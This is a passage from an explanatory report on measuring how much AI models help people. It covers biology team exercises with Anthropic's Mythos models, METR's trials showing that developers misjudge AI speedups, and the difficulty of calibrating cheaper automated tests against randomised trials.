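In another exercise with Mythos 5, three teams with general biologists competed against three with specialists, and every team had the model. Two of the general teams beat all the specialist teams. Anthropic says this suggests that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, but six equally good teams would produce the same result one time in five. Graders also estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but this is an expert guess because no team worked without it.

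These exercises used newer models than Hong and colleagues' trial, but none of them can update its estimate because they tested written work, mostly by people with doctorates.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Asking people how much a model helped them is much cheaper than running a trial. But this too is a measurement tool, and its accuracy is known mainly from a trial METR ran in 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI.

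The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, a typical programmer would have believed it took 80 minutes with AI when it took 119.

The programmers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But their forecasts with and without AI were wrong about whether AI would make the work faster or slower.

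The measured times were also self-reported, though screen recordings provided a partial check. Reporting how long a task took is easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions, which nobody can observe. METR (2025) considered the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the slowdown finding. The slowdown may depend on the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects or on the AI tools of early 2025.

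METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, and the results suggested that AI had become more helpful. Among 10 programmers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

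Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 6 hours on each of three tasks and nothing on the rest, so the true saving is 18%. If the programmer withholds two of the three tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of 7.5%. This error is dangerous for a safety claim because it makes the model look safer than it is by leaving out tasks where uplift is largest.

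Self-reports remain hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

A regulator can't fix this by subtracting the error found in 2025, because there is little reason to expect the same error elsewhere. Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people with models came to believe that the models were helping them less, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

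### Calibrating cheaper tests against trials

Trials are slow compared with AI development. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and two months later Anthropic was reporting on Mythos Preview. New models also came out during the trial, so the help participants received changed partway through. Using a single version of the model throughout avoids this, but the result becomes outdated sooner.

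Stricter standards of proof would require even larger trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. In the earlier example, this would raise the required size of each group from about 320 people to about 540. The stricter threshold would reduce the risk of reporting an uplift that doesn't exist, but a trial that adopted it without adding people would be more likely to miss a real one.

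*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should not seek statistical power or test hypotheses. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can show where a model helps, as the intermediate steps did in Hong and colleagues' trial. But developers already use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards, so they need to know how large the uplift could be.

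Another response is to run occasional trials and use them to calibrate cheaper tests, which could then cover the models released in between. METR (2026) tried one possible test of this kind on 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with an AI programming tool. An AI model estimated how long each piece of work would have taken without AI, and METR divided this by the time the person had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR regards these as rough upper limits, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. It checked the AI model's estimates against only 34 human estimates, which are also guesses about work without AI. Epoch AI adapted the method to changes in the code of OpenAI's Codex, but had nothing to check its estimates of working hours against.

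Automated tests of biological knowledge are another candidate, and Anthropic's results show why they need calibration. Mythos Preview passed the "notable" level on two automated tests of long virology tasks, but people who used it fell well short of the threshold in the uplift trial. Its automated scores were only 0.02 and 0.03 higher than those of Opus 4.6, while the average number of critical failures fell by 2.3. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on both tests, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that left out steps the graders rewarded, rather than a real loss of capability.

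To calibrate such a test, researchers would need to run it alongside several trials with different models. Suppose the test indicates that a model makes people 3 times as successful, but a trial finds 1.5 times. The right correction could be to halve the test's result or to subtract 1.5. For a later model with a test result of 6, the first correction gives 3 and the second gives 4.5, and researchers can't tell from one trial which is right. The calibrated test also can't be more certain than the trials used to calibrate it. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task is about 3.5 times the lower end, so a test calibrated only against that estimate would be at least as uncertain.

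Published work does not yet provide such a calibration. In February 2026, METR listed a comparison between its work-record method and a randomised trial as future work. In May, it knew of only one study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. In that study, METR's own 2025 trial, the survey answers and experimental results conflicted on whether AI helped.
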